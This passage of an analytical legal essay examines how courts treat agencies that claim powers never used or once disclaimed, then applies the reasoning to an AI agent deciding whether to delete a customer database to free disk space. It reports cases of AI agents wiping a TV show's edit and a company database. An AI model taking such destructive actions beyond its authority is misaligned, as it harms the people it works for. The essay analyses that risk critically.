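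The majority also refused to count trading programs that the EPA ran under other sections of the Clean Air Act. Kavanaugh joined that opinion, and four years later he relied on tariffs under two statutes other than IEEPA. His reliance on TWEA is defensible because Congress copied its words into IEEPA, but his reliance on the oil fees is harder to reconcile with his 2022 vote.

### An old reading applied to a new gas

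In *Utility Air*, the EPA could point to its 1978 reading of "any air pollutant" as any pollutant that it regulated, a practice much older than the mercury rule. If the disputed power is requiring permits for regulated pollutants, the agency had used it for decades, as Heinzerling pointed out. If the power is requiring a permit because of greenhouse gases alone, the EPA had never used it before.

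The narrow description is not very persuasive by itself, because every pollutant is new to the program at some point. Roberts gave a better one when he summarized the case in *West Virginia*. He wrote that the EPA's reading would have covered millions of small sources, such as hotels and office buildings, that had never needed these permits. That difference mattered to how the permit programs worked, and it would have mattered just as much if the new pollutant had not been a greenhouse gas.

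But the EPA had not tried to make all those owners get permits. Its Tailoring Rule exempted them for at least several years, so Roberts was describing the power that the agency's reading implied, not the part it was using. A court can reasonably judge a power by its full extent, since an agency might use the rest later, but it should then judge the old practice the same way. The 1978 reading also implied that the EPA could extend the permit requirement to any pollutant it chose to regulate, however common. By that measure the power was as large in 1978 as in 2010, but by 2010 the agency regulated a gas that almost every building with a furnace emits.

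### How similar a precedent has to be

After *West Virginia*, lawyers had good reason to look for earlier uses of any power an agency wanted to defend. In *Additional legal analysis after West Virginia v. EPA*, Brunstein, Goodson and Lienke (2023) wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about its proposal to make companies disclose climate-related information to investors. They work at the Institute for Policy Integrity, a think tank at New York University. They had already sent the SEC a list of precedents going back nearly sixty years, and this time they enclosed an article by Brunstein and Goodson on why such lists matter.

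Brunstein and Goodson argue that Roberts applied a test with two necessary conditions, that the agency's action be "unheralded" and that it transform the agency's authority. On their reading, an agency that can show a good precedent therefore escapes the major questions doctrine, however much its rule costs. As support, they note that Roberts discussed the EPA's earlier rules separately from the change in its role, and that he did not mention compliance costs or the number of people affected when he explained why the case was a major one.

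They take "unheralded" to mean unlike anything the agency has done before. A precedent need not be identical to the new rule, because repeating an old rule would be pointless. They suggest asking whether the agency has used "similar tools to pursue similar ends". They admit that nobody knows how similar the precedent must be, or whether one under another section of the same law can ever count, and they call for more research on both questions. They also relay other scholars' advice that agencies consider precedents while writing a rule, not just after someone sues.

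Their question is a sensible start, but it does not explain the case they took it from. The mercury rule had a similar purpose, reducing pollution from power plants, and used a similar tool, tradable allowances, but the majority rejected it as a precedent. The SEC's opponents could reject older disclosure rules in the same way, by describing the proposal as the first SEC rule to make companies report their greenhouse gas emissions. The older rules would not refute that description.

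The tariff case also suggests that costs still matter. Roberts, again joined by two colleagues, relied on the tariffs' projected effect on the deficit and wrote that the stakes dwarfed those of earlier major questions cases. A good precedent may therefore protect an agency less than Brunstein and colleagues hoped.

Lower courts have not settled how to choose a description either. An appeals court heard the herring boat case in 2022, less than two months after *West Virginia*, and dealt with the doctrine in a few lines. It reasoned that the fisheries agency had experience in one industry and was claiming "no broader power to regulate the national economy". The stakes were low enough that the court did not have to decide whether charging herring boats for observers was a new power or a small variation on an old one.

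The appeals court that heard the tariff case in 2025 had a harder time avoiding the question, because its predecessor had upheld Nixon's surcharge. It ruled against tariffs that were "unbounded in scope, amount, and duration". That wording defines the new power by its size and does not rule out a limited surcharge like Nixon's. Four judges went further, writing that IEEPA allowed no tariffs at all. Four others dissented, and Judge Taranto wrote for them that if the power needed some earlier sign that it existed, Nixon's proclamation and the *Yoshida* ruling had supplied one.

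### Ways to fix the description

Judges would have less freedom if they always compared the same feature of the old and new acts. The table shows how the powers in the three disputes would be classified using each of four possible features.

| Feature compared | 2025 tariffs | Clean Power Plan | Greenhouse gas permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of tool | Used in 1971, under TWEA | Used in 2005 if the tool is trading; new if it is a limit based mainly on shifting generation | Used since the program began |
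| Parties reached | Used: importers already faced IEEPA restrictions | Used: the EPA already regulated power plants | New for hotels, shops and offices |
| Scale | New | New | New, without the Tailoring Rule |
| Statute's own categories | Used: presidents had often regulated imports | Used: every such rule chose a "system" | Used: the EPA had long regulated "air pollutants" |

Comparing tools seems natural, since officials usually think about their powers in terms of what they can do. One weakness is that tools have no fixed boundaries, as the argument over trading shows. Another is that a trivial use would count as precedent for an enormous one. If a president had used IEEPA in 1985 to put a 1% duty on one product from one country, the tariffs of 2025 would have had a precedent by this measure, but the majority probably would have given it little weight.

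Comparing the parties regulated works well when the worry is surprise. A hotel owner who has never needed a pollution permit has more reason to complain than a steel company that already has one. But this comparison misses large changes in how an agency treats people it already regulates, so it would count even the Clean Power Plan as routine. It would also make some ordinary rules look suspicious. The EPA's first limits on landfill gases under the same section applied to owners its earlier rules for acid plants and pulp mills had not covered, yet Roberts listed all of these rules as normal uses of the power.

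Comparing the scale of past and present uses would prevent a tiny precedent from supporting a huge power, but judges can measure scale in several ways. Nixon's headline surcharge rate of 10% equaled the minimum rate that Trump set for all trading partners. Nixon's surcharge looks much smaller if a judge considers its effective rate or how long it lasted, and larger again if she considers that it had no end date when he announced it. Considering scale also lets a court count the same fact twice, because a rule's size would show both that the power is new and that it is important. Brunstein and Goodson's two conditions would then largely merge into one.

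An advantage of using the statute's own categories is that Congress chose them. But they are often as broad as the words in dispute, so almost nothing would count as new. Using them can also assume the answer. Presidents had often "regulated" imports by blocking them, but the justices had to decide whether imposing a tariff also counts as regulating them.

Kavanaugh cited the Supreme Court's 2022 ruling on hospital workers as a case where a broad comparison favored the government. The majority relied on the health department's other safety requirements and on states' existing vaccination rules. But he had also joined the OSHA ruling of the same day, which used a much narrower comparison.

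No single feature works in every case, but a court can choose one by asking whether the earlier use was open to the same legal objection as the new use. In the tariff case, the main objection was that a power to regulate does not include a power to tax. Embargoes and sanctions are not open to that objection, so they are poor precedents for tariffs. Nixon's surcharge was open to it whatever its rate or duration, so Roberts's points about the surcharge's small size matter less than the fact that the argument for it came late and relied on a different statute.

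Under the same method, the mercury rule carries some weight, to the extent that shifting made its cap stricter. The EPA's 1978 reading carries very little, because the objection in *Utility Air* was that the permit programs could not handle millions of small sources. None of the earlier pollutants had brought those sources into the programs, so the officials who adopted the reading had no reason to think about that problem.

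The method does not help when the only objection is that the power is too large. The court then has to decide how much larger a new use may be than earlier uses, and statutes rarely set a numerical limit.

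## When an agency changes its mind about its own powers

When an agency claims a new power, its own officials may have previously said that it did not have that power, which is more awkward for the agency than a lack of precedents.

The argument for holding an agency's earlier disclaimer against it borrows an idea from the law of evidence. Courts are wary of out-of-court statements, but they make an exception for a statement so damaging to the speaker that he would be unlikely to make it unless he believed it. Officials usually want more authority, so a statement that they lack it seems to fit this exception. But the disclaimer harms them only if they want to act. Officials who would rather do nothing can use it to end the argument, blame the legislature and avoid defending their inaction on its merits.

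Suppose someone asks the harbor agency whether it may close the port. The table uses invented figures for how officials might answer, and starts from even odds that the agency has this power.

| Officials' attitude to closures | Answer | Chance of that answer if the power exists | Chance if it does not | Probability of the power afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | "We cannot" | 10% | 40% | 20% |
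| Eager | "We can" | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Reluctant | "We cannot" | 60% | 90% | 40% |
| Reluctant | "We can" | 40% | 10% | 80% |

Officials' answers about whether their agency has a power are much more informative when they go against what the officials want. If officials who are reluctant to use the power say the agency lacks it, and successors who are eager to use it say the agency has it, the two answers cancel out and the court is back at a 50% chance that the power exists.

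### From octane labels to non-compete clauses

In 1971 the FTC required gasoline pumps to display octane numbers. Two trade associations and 34 refiners sued. The FTC's statute describes a case-by-case procedure in which the agency issues a complaint, holds a hearing and orders the offender to stop. Section 6(g) also lets the agency "make rules and regulations for the purpose of carrying out" the statute. The refiners argued that this provision covered only procedural rules.

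The FTC's history supported the argument that it lacked the power to make binding rules of conduct. It had not claimed that power until 1962, 48 years after Congress created the agency. In its annual report for 1922, the FTC had indicated that it lacked the power, as did one of its lawyers before a House committee in 1951 and its chairman in a 1960 article. A later chairman, Paul Rand Dixon, told Congress the same in 1966, four years after the Commission announced that it would make such rules.

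A trial judge ruled for the refiners, but a federal appeals court reversed that decision in *National Petroleum Refiners Association v. FTC* (1973). Judge J. Skelly Wright, writing for the court, quoted Justice Jackson's remark in *Morton Salt* that an agency does not lose a power by leaving it dormant. Wright accepted that courts normally give great weight to an agency's early view of its statute, but thought they should give it less when the question requires no special expertise. Judges could interpret the congressional debates of 1914 as well as commissioners could. Wright found those debates inconclusive and decided that the earlier officials had relied on an "unduly crabbed and cautious analysis".

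That approach makes sense when a court can check the reasons for a disclaimer, because a conclusion based on bad reasons adds little evidence. It works less well for the 1922 report, because the officials who wrote it only eight years after the statute may have known things about the statute that the printed debates leave out.

Wright found the refiners' ratification argument more troubling. Between 1939 and 1967 Congress had passed five laws that let the Commission make rules about particular subjects, such as wool, furs and packaging. The refiners argued that these laws would have been unnecessary if the Commission could already make rules about everything. Wright answered that Congress might have acted out of caution, to avoid lawsuits. A House committee had noted in 1966 that no court had yet ruled on the Commission's general authority, and some senators had called the new packaging power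 redundant. The Commission had also testified in favor of the wool bill. An agency that wants a bill passed has a motive to deny that it already has the power, even if its officials are eager to regulate.

The tobacco companies won with a similar argument in 2000, but their evidence was stronger. A legislature can easily grant the same power twice to be safe, but the tobacco laws set up a separate scheme that fitted poorly with the FDA's usual methods. There was also less sign before 1992 that Congress considered the FDA's authority an open question.

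In 1975 Congress gave the FTC express power to make rules about unfair or deceptive practices, with extra procedures. It added that this did not affect whatever authority the Commission had to make rules about unfair methods of competition. For the next half century the Commission issued no rule based on unfair competition alone. Because an appeals court had already ruled that the Commission held this power, its inaction suggests that it was slow to make such rules even when it believed it could, rather than that it thought it lacked the power. That also makes its inaction before 1962 weaker evidence that it thought so then.

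The long pause ended in April 2024, when the Commission voted 3–2 to ban nearly all non-compete clauses, which stop employees from leaving to join or start a rival business. The Commission estimated that these clauses bound about 30 million workers. In August Judge Ada Brown, in Texas, set the rule aside nationwide in *Ryan LLC v. FTC*. She called section 6(g) a "housekeeping statute" and noted that Congress had set no penalty for breaking rules made under it. Four weeks earlier, a judge in Pennsylvania had decided that the Commission probably did have the power. Brown did not have to follow Wright's decision because his court sits in Washington.

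The Commission appealed, but in September 2025 a new majority dropped the case. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had voted against the rule in 2024 partly because he thought the Commission lacked the authority to make it. Under his leadership, the Commission kept bringing cases against individual employers over their non-compete clauses. This makes his disclaimer more credible than one from an official who wanted to leave such clauses alone, although he also had policy objections to a general ban.

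### More than ten decisions about bump stocks

The disclaimers in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024) are harder to explain as a matter of convenience. A 1934 federal law defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot automatically "by a single function of the trigger". A bump stock lets a semiautomatic rifle slide back and forth with its own recoil, so the trigger repeatedly strikes the shooter's finger. Over nearly a decade, under several administrations, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) decided more than ten times that rifles with such stocks were not machine guns. In October 2017 a gunman using bump stocks killed about 60 people in Las Vegas. The following year ATF reversed itself and told owners to destroy their bump stocks or hand them in.

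The Supreme Court ruled against ATF, six to three. Justice Clarence Thomas relied mainly on the mechanics, reasoning that the trigger has to reset and function again for every shot. He cited ATF's earlier position to answer the argument that this reading would make the law easy to evade. He thought ATF could hardly make that argument after holding the same reading itself for almost ten years.

Thomas could have relied more on the earlier decisions. Each concerned a real product, so ATF had many occasions to assert its power. Many date from the Obama administration, which wanted stricter gun laws and had no obvious reason to deny a power it held. ATF admitted in 2018, though, that the earlier decisions contained little legal analysis, so later officials may have been repeating the first one. The reversal came from an administration that generally opposed gun control, which would normally make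 it more credible. But the president had ordered action after a massacre, and officials under that kind of pressure may accept a reading they would otherwise doubt.

### Greenhouse gases, 1998 to 2026

The EPA has changed its mind about greenhouse gases more often than either of these agencies did about its powers.

| Date | President | What the EPA said or did |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Clinton | Its general counsel writes that carbon dioxide falls within the Clean Air Act's definition of "air pollutant"; the agency makes no rule |
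| 2003 | George W. Bush | Refuses a petition to regulate new cars' emissions, saying that it lacks the power |
| 2008 | George W. Bush | After losing in the Supreme Court, asks for comments and warns of an "unprecedented expansion" of its authority |
| 2009–10 | Obama | Finds that the gases endanger public health and welfare, and sets the first standards for cars |
| 2020 | Trump | Replaces Obama's standards with weaker ones under the same power |
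| 2021–24 | Biden | Issues stricter standards |
| 2026 | Trump | Repeals all of them, saying that the Act never gave it the power |

The EPA's 2003 disclaimer of power over greenhouse gases was convenient for the agency. It said that it could not regulate them, and that it would not do so even if it could, because President Bush preferred research, voluntary measures and international negotiation. When an agency gives both answers, a court can see that disclaiming the power did not require the agency to give up anything it wanted to do.

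In 2003 the EPA refused to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles, saying that the Clean Air Act gave it no power to do so and that it would not use the power if it had it. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected both grounds by five votes to four. Justice Stevens held that the Act's broad definition of "air pollutant" plainly includes greenhouse gases. The EPA had compared itself to the FDA in the tobacco case, but Stevens answered that the EPA, unlike the FDA, had not spent decades denying its power and had affirmed it in 1998. Although the 1998 memorandum had led to no regulation, because of it the EPA could not present its 2003 position as a settled understanding on which Congress might have relied.

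Most entries in the table match what the president at the time wanted, so they are weak evidence of what the statute means. The 2020 rule is the best exception, because an administration that disliked climate regulation still issued greenhouse gas standards when it might have denied having the power. But a 2012 appeals court decision had upheld the EPA's finding and the first car standards, so the administration may have kept the program because it expected to lose in court otherwise.

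The latest reversal is the EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), which took effect on April 20. The Clean Air Act requires the agency to set emission standards for new vehicles if their emissions contribute to "air pollution" that may endanger public health or welfare. The EPA now reads "air pollution" as pollution that causes harm through local or regional exposure, which excludes climate change. It argues that *Massachusetts v. EPA* decided only what counts as an "air pollutant". It also invokes the major questions doctrine, and it calculates that ending all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would lower global temperatures in 2100 by only about 0.037°C.

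The distinction between a pollutant and pollution has some support in *Utility Air*, where Justice Scalia held that "air pollutant" can have a narrower meaning in some parts of the Act. But in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, Justice Stevens had sent the case back so that the EPA could decide whether the gases met the test for regulating vehicles or explain why the science was too uncertain. Sending it back would have had little point if the test could never cover climate change.

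The EPA also relies on non-use, citing at least fifteen rules it issued under this provision before 2009, all about local or regional pollution. Those rules dealt with substances like carbon monoxide and soot, so they were not occasions to regulate greenhouse gases. The clearest early occasion was a petition that 19 environmental groups filed in 1999, which the agency answered with the 2003 disclaimer. The EPA adds that "as recently as 2008" it had correctly understood the Act as a law about local and regional pollution. But the 2008 notice mostly warned that regulation would be sweeping and costly. It also set out how the agency might make the required finding, which would be odd if the agency believed it had no power to make one.

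The challenges to the rescission are before the federal appeals court in Washington. According to Francis Menton's *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (2026), a blog post by a supporter of the rescission, the court postponed the main briefs in April until it had dealt with preliminary motions. Jones (2026) reported in *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* that Massachusetts, California and other states petitioned in March and that their case was still pending on November 19.

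### What an agency must explain

American law allows agencies to change their positions. After a new administration cancelled a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts in cars, the Supreme Court held in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) that an agency needs a reasoned explanation to repeal a rule, just as it does to make one. The Court found that this agency had never explained why it did not simply require airbags. *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) concerned a new policy of punishing broadcasters for isolated swear words. Justice Scalia wrote that an agency must acknowledge the change, have good reasons for the new policy and stay within its statute, but need not show that the new policy is better than the old one. It must give a fuller explanation if it contradicts its earlier findings of fact or if people have relied heavily on the old policy.

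These rules test only the agency's reasoning. Even an excellent explanation cannot give an agency a power it lacks, so an agency that claims a power it once disclaimed must satisfy these rules and also have the power.

Under *Chevron*, a reversal about the law was easier to confuse with a change of policy, because an agency could switch between permissible readings of an unclear statute if it explained why. Since *Loper Bright*, such a reversal has been more like a change of argument, and the inconsistency weakens the argument. That counts against the EPA in 2026 as much as it would against an agency claiming a new power. *National Petroleum Refiners* might also be a closer case today. Wright's insistence on independent judgment is now the general rule, but so is giving particular attention to early and consistent interpretations, and the Commission initially disclaimed the power.

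The EPA also defends its reversal by arguing that voters chose a new president in 2024 after a campaign in which climate policy was a major issue, which it calls an "independent and sufficient basis" for revising its legal interpretations. An election is a good reason to reexamine a statute, but it cannot be evidence of what Congress meant decades earlier. The EPA cites Justice William Rehnquist's separate opinion in *State Farm* for support, but he was writing about an administration's freedom to weigh costs and benefits within the limits Congress has set.

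A disclaimer also reduces what an agency has to explain. In 2025 the EPA proposed to repeal the vehicle standards partly by making new scientific findings about climate change. It received many comments on the science and dropped that argument from the final rule, because an agency without the power has no need to resolve the scientific dispute. It also concluded that it could not phase out the standards for people who had relied on them. If the EPA is right about the law, both conclusions largely follow. But they show how much easier it is for an agency to defend a claim that it lacks a power than a decision not to use it, and why a court should examine a disclaimer as skeptically as a claim of power.

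### Does long use prove a power?

As Jackson also wrote in *Morton Salt*, an agency cannot acquire a power by exercising it unchallenged, though long use ought to be evidence for a power if long non-use is evidence against it. The FTC lost on the ground that unchallenged use does not confer a power in *Federal Trade Commission v. Guignon* (1968), which concerned whether its own lawyers could ask a trial court to enforce its subpoenas or had to go through the Attorney General. The Commission cited many cases in which its lawyers had sought enforcement themselves, including one from the same appeals court. Chief Judge Vogel replied that nobody in those cases had questioned the practice, and that only Congress could give the Commission the power.

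An agency's use of a power can be evidence that Congress granted it. In *United States v. Midwest Oil Co.* (1915), the Supreme Court upheld President Taft's order closing public land to oil claims, although a statute had declared such land open. Presidents had made at least 252 similar orders over several decades, and Congress had known of them and let them stand. The Court agreed that officials cannot create a power by their own conduct, but it inferred from the long practice that Congress had consented.

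An agency's use of a power is usually more self-serving evidence than its restraint, since the agency may be overreaching. But use also tends to provoke more challenges. If companies pay heavily to obey a rule for decades and their lawyers never find a good argument against it, such an argument is probably hard to find. Subpoenas are a poor test, because a company that receives one seldom cares which government lawyer asked the court to enforce it. Vogel also had good evidence against the FTC's having the power, since other agencies with nearly identical provisions all went through the Justice Department, and the Attorney General told the court that the FTC had to do the same.

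By these standards, the EPA's greenhouse gas program is fairly good evidence that the agency has the power it now denies. Three administrations, including President Trump's first, used the power. Car makers had strong reason to look for flaws in rules that cost them billions of dollars, and the 2012 challenge failed. Congress also built on the practice to some extent when its 2022 climate law created several grant programs under the Clean Air Act that define greenhouse gases as "air pollutants", though each definition applies only to its own section. But the practice began 39 years after the 1970 Act, so it cannot show how the first officials read the statute. The judges who upheld the program in 2012 also relied heavily on a broad reading of *Massachusetts* that the Supreme Court narrowed two years later in *Utility Air*.

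## Should an AI agent distrust a reading no one has acted on before?

An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for someone with little supervision, can face a small version of the problem that courts face with old statutes. It often works under a *standing instruction*, which applies to many tasks until someone withdraws it. The instruction's wording may cover things that nobody has ever used it for.

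Suppose a company tells an agent to "keep the server from running out of space". The agent runs every night, and in 400 runs it has deleted only temporary files. Tonight the disk is nearly full, few temporary files are left, and the agent finds a large customer database that nobody has opened for two years. Deleting it would free enough space. But the agent would be relying on a *first-time reading*, an interpretation that has it do a kind of thing never before done under the instruction. The company is the agent's *principal*, the body it acts for and whose instructions define its authority. The company may have meant "delete whatever we need least" or only "clear out the junk".

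### What 400 quiet nights are worth

The agent should not count all 400 nights against the wider reading. On most of them, deleting temporary files freed enough space, so even an agent with authority to delete databases would have had no need to delete any. Suppose the disk filled despite this on only 3 of the 400 nights. Suppose also that the words alone give the wider authority a 50% probability, and that an agent holding it would have used it on half of such nights. The chance that it would have held back all three times is one in eight. By the formula from the harbor example, the probability of the wider authority then falls from 50% to about 11%.

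Even counting three occasions may overstate the evidence. If the same model handled all three nights with the same instruction, it probably did the same thing each time for the same reason, much as an agency's lawyers may repeat one early opinion for decades. If the runs count as a single occasion, the probability falls only to about 33%. An agent that considers the two ways of counting equally likely to be right should end up at about 24%.

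### The cost of a wrong deletion

The damage an action could do is a much stronger reason for caution than the history is. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) shows how to weigh that damage for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and guessed whether to open the calendar. The program could act or do nothing, and the user might or might not want it to act, so there were four outcomes with different values. Acting is better than doing nothing once the probability that the user wants the action exceeds *L* / (*L* + *G*), where *G* is the gain from a right action and *L* is the loss from a wrong one, each compared with doing nothing.

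If wrongly deleting the database does 50 times as much harm as rightly deleting it does good, deletion is worthwhile only when the agent's confidence is above 50/51, or about 98%. An agent at 50% should leave the database alone even on its first night, when it has no history. The three nights matter only to an agent that was already nearly certain. If the words and context made it 99% sure, three independent occasions would lower its confidence to about 93%, well below the threshold, and a single occasion would lower it to almost exactly 98%.

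A ratio of 50 is not too high for this kind of mistake, because the gain is only some disk space, which the company could buy instead. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that wiped a finished season and months of work. Agents can also do the damage before anyone can step in. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the coding agent Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds.

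The timing of the new reading is also a reason to distrust it. The agent considers the database only because its usual method has failed and it is about to fail at its task. An agent that tries interpretations until one permits success will tend to find one, just as officials may look harder at an old statute after the legislature has refused to pass a new one.

### Reasons not to hold the history against it

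The agent may know very little about those 400 nights. Many agents begin each run without memory of the last one, and the log may go back only a week. If the disk did not fill that week, the log shows seven nights without a deletion, but none when the disk was full, so the agent's estimate should stay at 50%. The agent may also be wrong to think the use is new. An administrator may have deleted old databases by hand under the same instruction before the company had an agent, and the agent's log would not show it.

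Tonight may also differ from the three earlier nights. If the database belongs to a customer who closed its account last month, the company still needed the data on those nights, so the agent's restraint then is no evidence about its authority tonight. OSHA could similarly argue that it went half a century without a broad vaccination rule because circumstances had not called for one.

A more basic objection is that the earlier runs had no special information. The inference in *Bunte Brothers* depended on officials who presumably knew their statute well. The model reads the same eight words every night, so on the twelfth night it had no more information about what the company meant than on the 401st. If it left the database alone because its training made it overly cautious, it would have done so with or without the authority, and the formula leaves the probability at 50%. Even the 33% figure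 assumes that the model's habit had some connection with what the company wanted.

Refusing every first use would also defeat the purpose of a general instruction. Even deleting temporary files was a first use on the first night. The company gave a general instruction instead of a list of files because it did not want to predict everything that might fill a disk. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a law article that applies ideas from agency law to AI, points out that a principal may leave an instruction vague on purpose because it cannot describe every contingency in advance or expects the agent to be better placed to decide.

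These arguments are good reasons to raise the estimate from 11% back toward 50%, but not to anywhere near 98%. They matter much more when a mistake would do little harm. Suppose the agent has instead found a folder of cached images that the server can rebuild in an hour, and that wrongly deleting them would do half as much harm as rightly deleting them would do good. The threshold is then 33%, so an agent whose estimate is 50% should delete them even though no earlier run has done so.

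### How the law treats human agents

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of case law that judges often follow, is the main statement of the American rules on how far a human agent may go under a general instruction. Under section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reproduces, an agent may do what the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, and whatever is "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. If the agent knows what the principal means by certain words, that meaning controls. Otherwise, the agent must read them as a reasonable person in its position would, taking account of its duty of loyalty and any surrounding facts it has notice of.

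Past practice can count as part of that context only if the agent has notice of it. A human agent would therefore not have to weigh a history they had no way of knowing about, but they could hardly ignore a log they had been told to read.

The section does not require a precedent for each act, but the act needs a sensible connection with the objective. Someone whose job is to drive a package across the country may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf, even on the first trip. In a 2018 case that Open Casebook describes, a tax and estate-planning lawyer signed an arbitration agreement that came with a client's hospital admission form. The court held that he had no authority to do so. The problem was that giving up her right to a trial had nothing to do with planning her estate, and it would have remained a problem even if he had signed such forms before without her knowledge.

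Deleting the database would save space, but a reasonable administrator would know that companies keep customer records for purposes such as tax audits and lawsuits. She would probably conclude that the instruction did not cover those records, and she could do so without considering whether anyone had read it more broadly before.

Urgency can widen an agent's authority. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent who had to choose a delivery service without direction. The agent probably had implied authority to pay more for FedEx because the matter was urgent and FedEx was commonly available. A nearly full disk is urgent too, but overpaying for a delivery is a small loss that the principal can usually recover from.

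Agency law also looks at what the principal wants when the agent acts, whereas courts treat a statute's meaning as fixed at enactment. Under section 2.01 in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority if, when it acts, it reasonably believes that the principal wants it to. Under section 3.09, authority ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. The company may have been happy to lose old databases when it wrote the instruction and have changed its mind since, perhaps after a customer sued. A human agent who knew about the lawsuit could not rely on what the company had originally meant.

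Human agents sometimes have a duty to ask for clarification. *Governing AI Agents* notes, however, that asking takes the principal's time and can undo the benefit of delegating. These rules do not bind an AI agent directly, because the Restatement treats computer programs, "at present", as instruments of the people who use them. The comparison with human agents therefore helps with interpretation but does not decide who pays for the lost data.

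### When a practice becomes evidence of an agreement

Contract law deals more directly with repeated conduct. Under section 202 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Contract Law*, courts give great weight to a "course of performance", meaning repeated conduct by one party that the other knew about and accepted despite having the chance to object. New York's commercial code has almost the same definition, in *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade* (New York State Senate, 2014).

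In one Restatement illustration, a man agreed to pay royalties for a secret antiseptic formula. Medical journals published the formula 50 years later, and he went on paying for another 25 years before he argued that his duty had ended with the secrecy. His payments were strong evidence against him. In another, several railroads agreed to share costs on a "wheelage basis" but for years divided them by stock ownership. That practice could not change the agreement's meaning, because stock ownership had no plausible connection with "wheelage".

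For the server, the result depends on what the company knew. Suppose that on each of the three nights its administrator received a report that the disk was full, the agent had deleted the temporary files, and the old database was still there. If she rented more storage each time, she paid money when she could have told the agent to delete the database. That would be better evidence for the narrow reading than anything the agent did by itself. If nobody read the reports, there was no course of performance, because the doctrine does not cover the acts of one party alone.

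Express words also carry more weight than practice under section 203, and the official comment adds that the law does not penalize a party for departing from its own earlier usage. Contract law therefore treats practice as evidence of meaning, much as Justice Kagan did in the tariff case. It has no general rule requiring clearer words for a new use.

### How the agent's position differs from an agency's

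A court interpreting the Clean Air Act cannot ask the Congress of 1970 what it meant, and it has to rule for one side or the other, so it uses even weak evidence like non-use. An AI agent can usually ask the company and get an answer the same day, so if it relies on non-use instead, it is guessing unnecessarily.

The principal can also correct an instruction easily. Congress took nine years to give the FDA power over tobacco, whereas the company needs one sentence: "You may delete databases that nobody has opened for a year." Wrongly declining therefore usually causes a few hours' delay, and Deacon and Litman's worry about slow amendment has much less force here. But a better instruction the next morning will not restore a database the agent deleted overnight.

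The principal may also never have noticed the earlier practice. Congress had heard the FDA's disclaimers about tobacco, but a company that installs an agent to free up disk space probably does so to avoid thinking about disk space. Its silence may mean that it approved of what the agent did, or that it didn't know, perhaps because the server never crashed and so nobody looked.

The agent's motives are harder to compare with an agency's. Courts treat an agency's restraint as evidence that it lacks a power partly because officials usually want power. Developers train agents both to finish tasks and to avoid damage, and the balance can shift when the company installs a new version of the model. The agent or its supervisor can therefore check whether a new reading comes from a change in the model or in the facts. If a new model proposes to delete the database on a night exactly like the three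 earlier ones, the model has changed and the company's wishes probably have not. If the same model reaches a new conclusion because the customer has closed its account, the facts have changed, and the reading deserves more trust.

An AI agent's first use of a power can also spread faster than an agency's. An agency that claims a new power usually has to publish a rule, and someone usually sues to challenge it. Companies run many copies of one model, and if each copy treats the others' logs as precedent, one unnoticed deletion could become general practice within days.

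### When to act, ask or decline

Horvitz added a third option to his calculation, asking the user. LookOut did nothing when the probability was low, asked when it was middling and acted when it was high. *Value of Information* (2026) generalizes this to any number of questions. The agent asks the question whose expected benefit most exceeds the burden of asking it, and commits to its best action when no question is worth asking.

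In the server example, if a right deletion is worth 1 and leaving the database alone is worth 0, a wrong deletion is worth −50. If *p* is the probability that the agent has the wider authority, deleting without asking is worth *p* − 50(1 − *p*). If asking reduces the value by 0.2 through delay and the administrator's time, and she answers correctly, asking is worth *p* − 0.2, because the agent will then delete only if it has the authority. The agent should therefore decline when *p* is below 20%, ask when it is between 20% and 99.6%, and delete without asking when it is higher.

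| Probability of authority | Value of deleting at once | Value of asking first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | −44.3 | −0.09 | Decline |
| 33% | −33.0 | 0.13 | Ask |
| 90% | −4.1 | 0.70 | Ask |
| 99% | 0.49 | 0.79 | Ask |
| 99.9% | 0.95 | 0.80 | Delete |

The history can change what the agent does at either end of this range. An agent that starts at 50% falls to 11% and declines if it counts three independent occasions, but falls to 33% and asks if it counts only one. An agent that starts at 99.9% falls to 99.2% if it counts three, so it asks instead of deleting.

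Asking is most valuable when the agent is already about 98% sure the answer is yes. If it doesn't ask, it must either give up a likely gain or take a small risk of a very large loss. An agent that is only 11% sure would leave the database alone anyway, and the answer would probably be no. An agent that stops asking once it feels fairly confident will skip its most valuable questions.

The middle range, in which the agent should ask, shrinks when mistakes do little harm. If a wrong action is no worse than asking a question, the agent should never ask. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that estimates the values of acting and asking before each step by considering what the user might want and how the user would reply. In a household planning task with simulated users, it satisfied 56%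 to 59% of their preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct an answer afterwards, it often estimated that asking first had no benefit.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that ordinary reasoning models asked for clarification less often as they put more effort into reasoning. That is a bad sign for first-time readings, because more reasoning may produce better arguments that "keep the server from running out of space" covers a database, but it cannot reveal a preference that the company never expressed.

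The burden of a question also depends on who has to answer it. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modeled several agents that share one busy supervisor. Each agent can search old records, ask, or do work that doesn't depend on the answer, and it can withdraw its question if a search succeeds first. They found that an agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, because the supervisor can reply while the agent works. Across 864 simulated sets of tasks, their method for coordinating the agents reduced costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules for when to ask.

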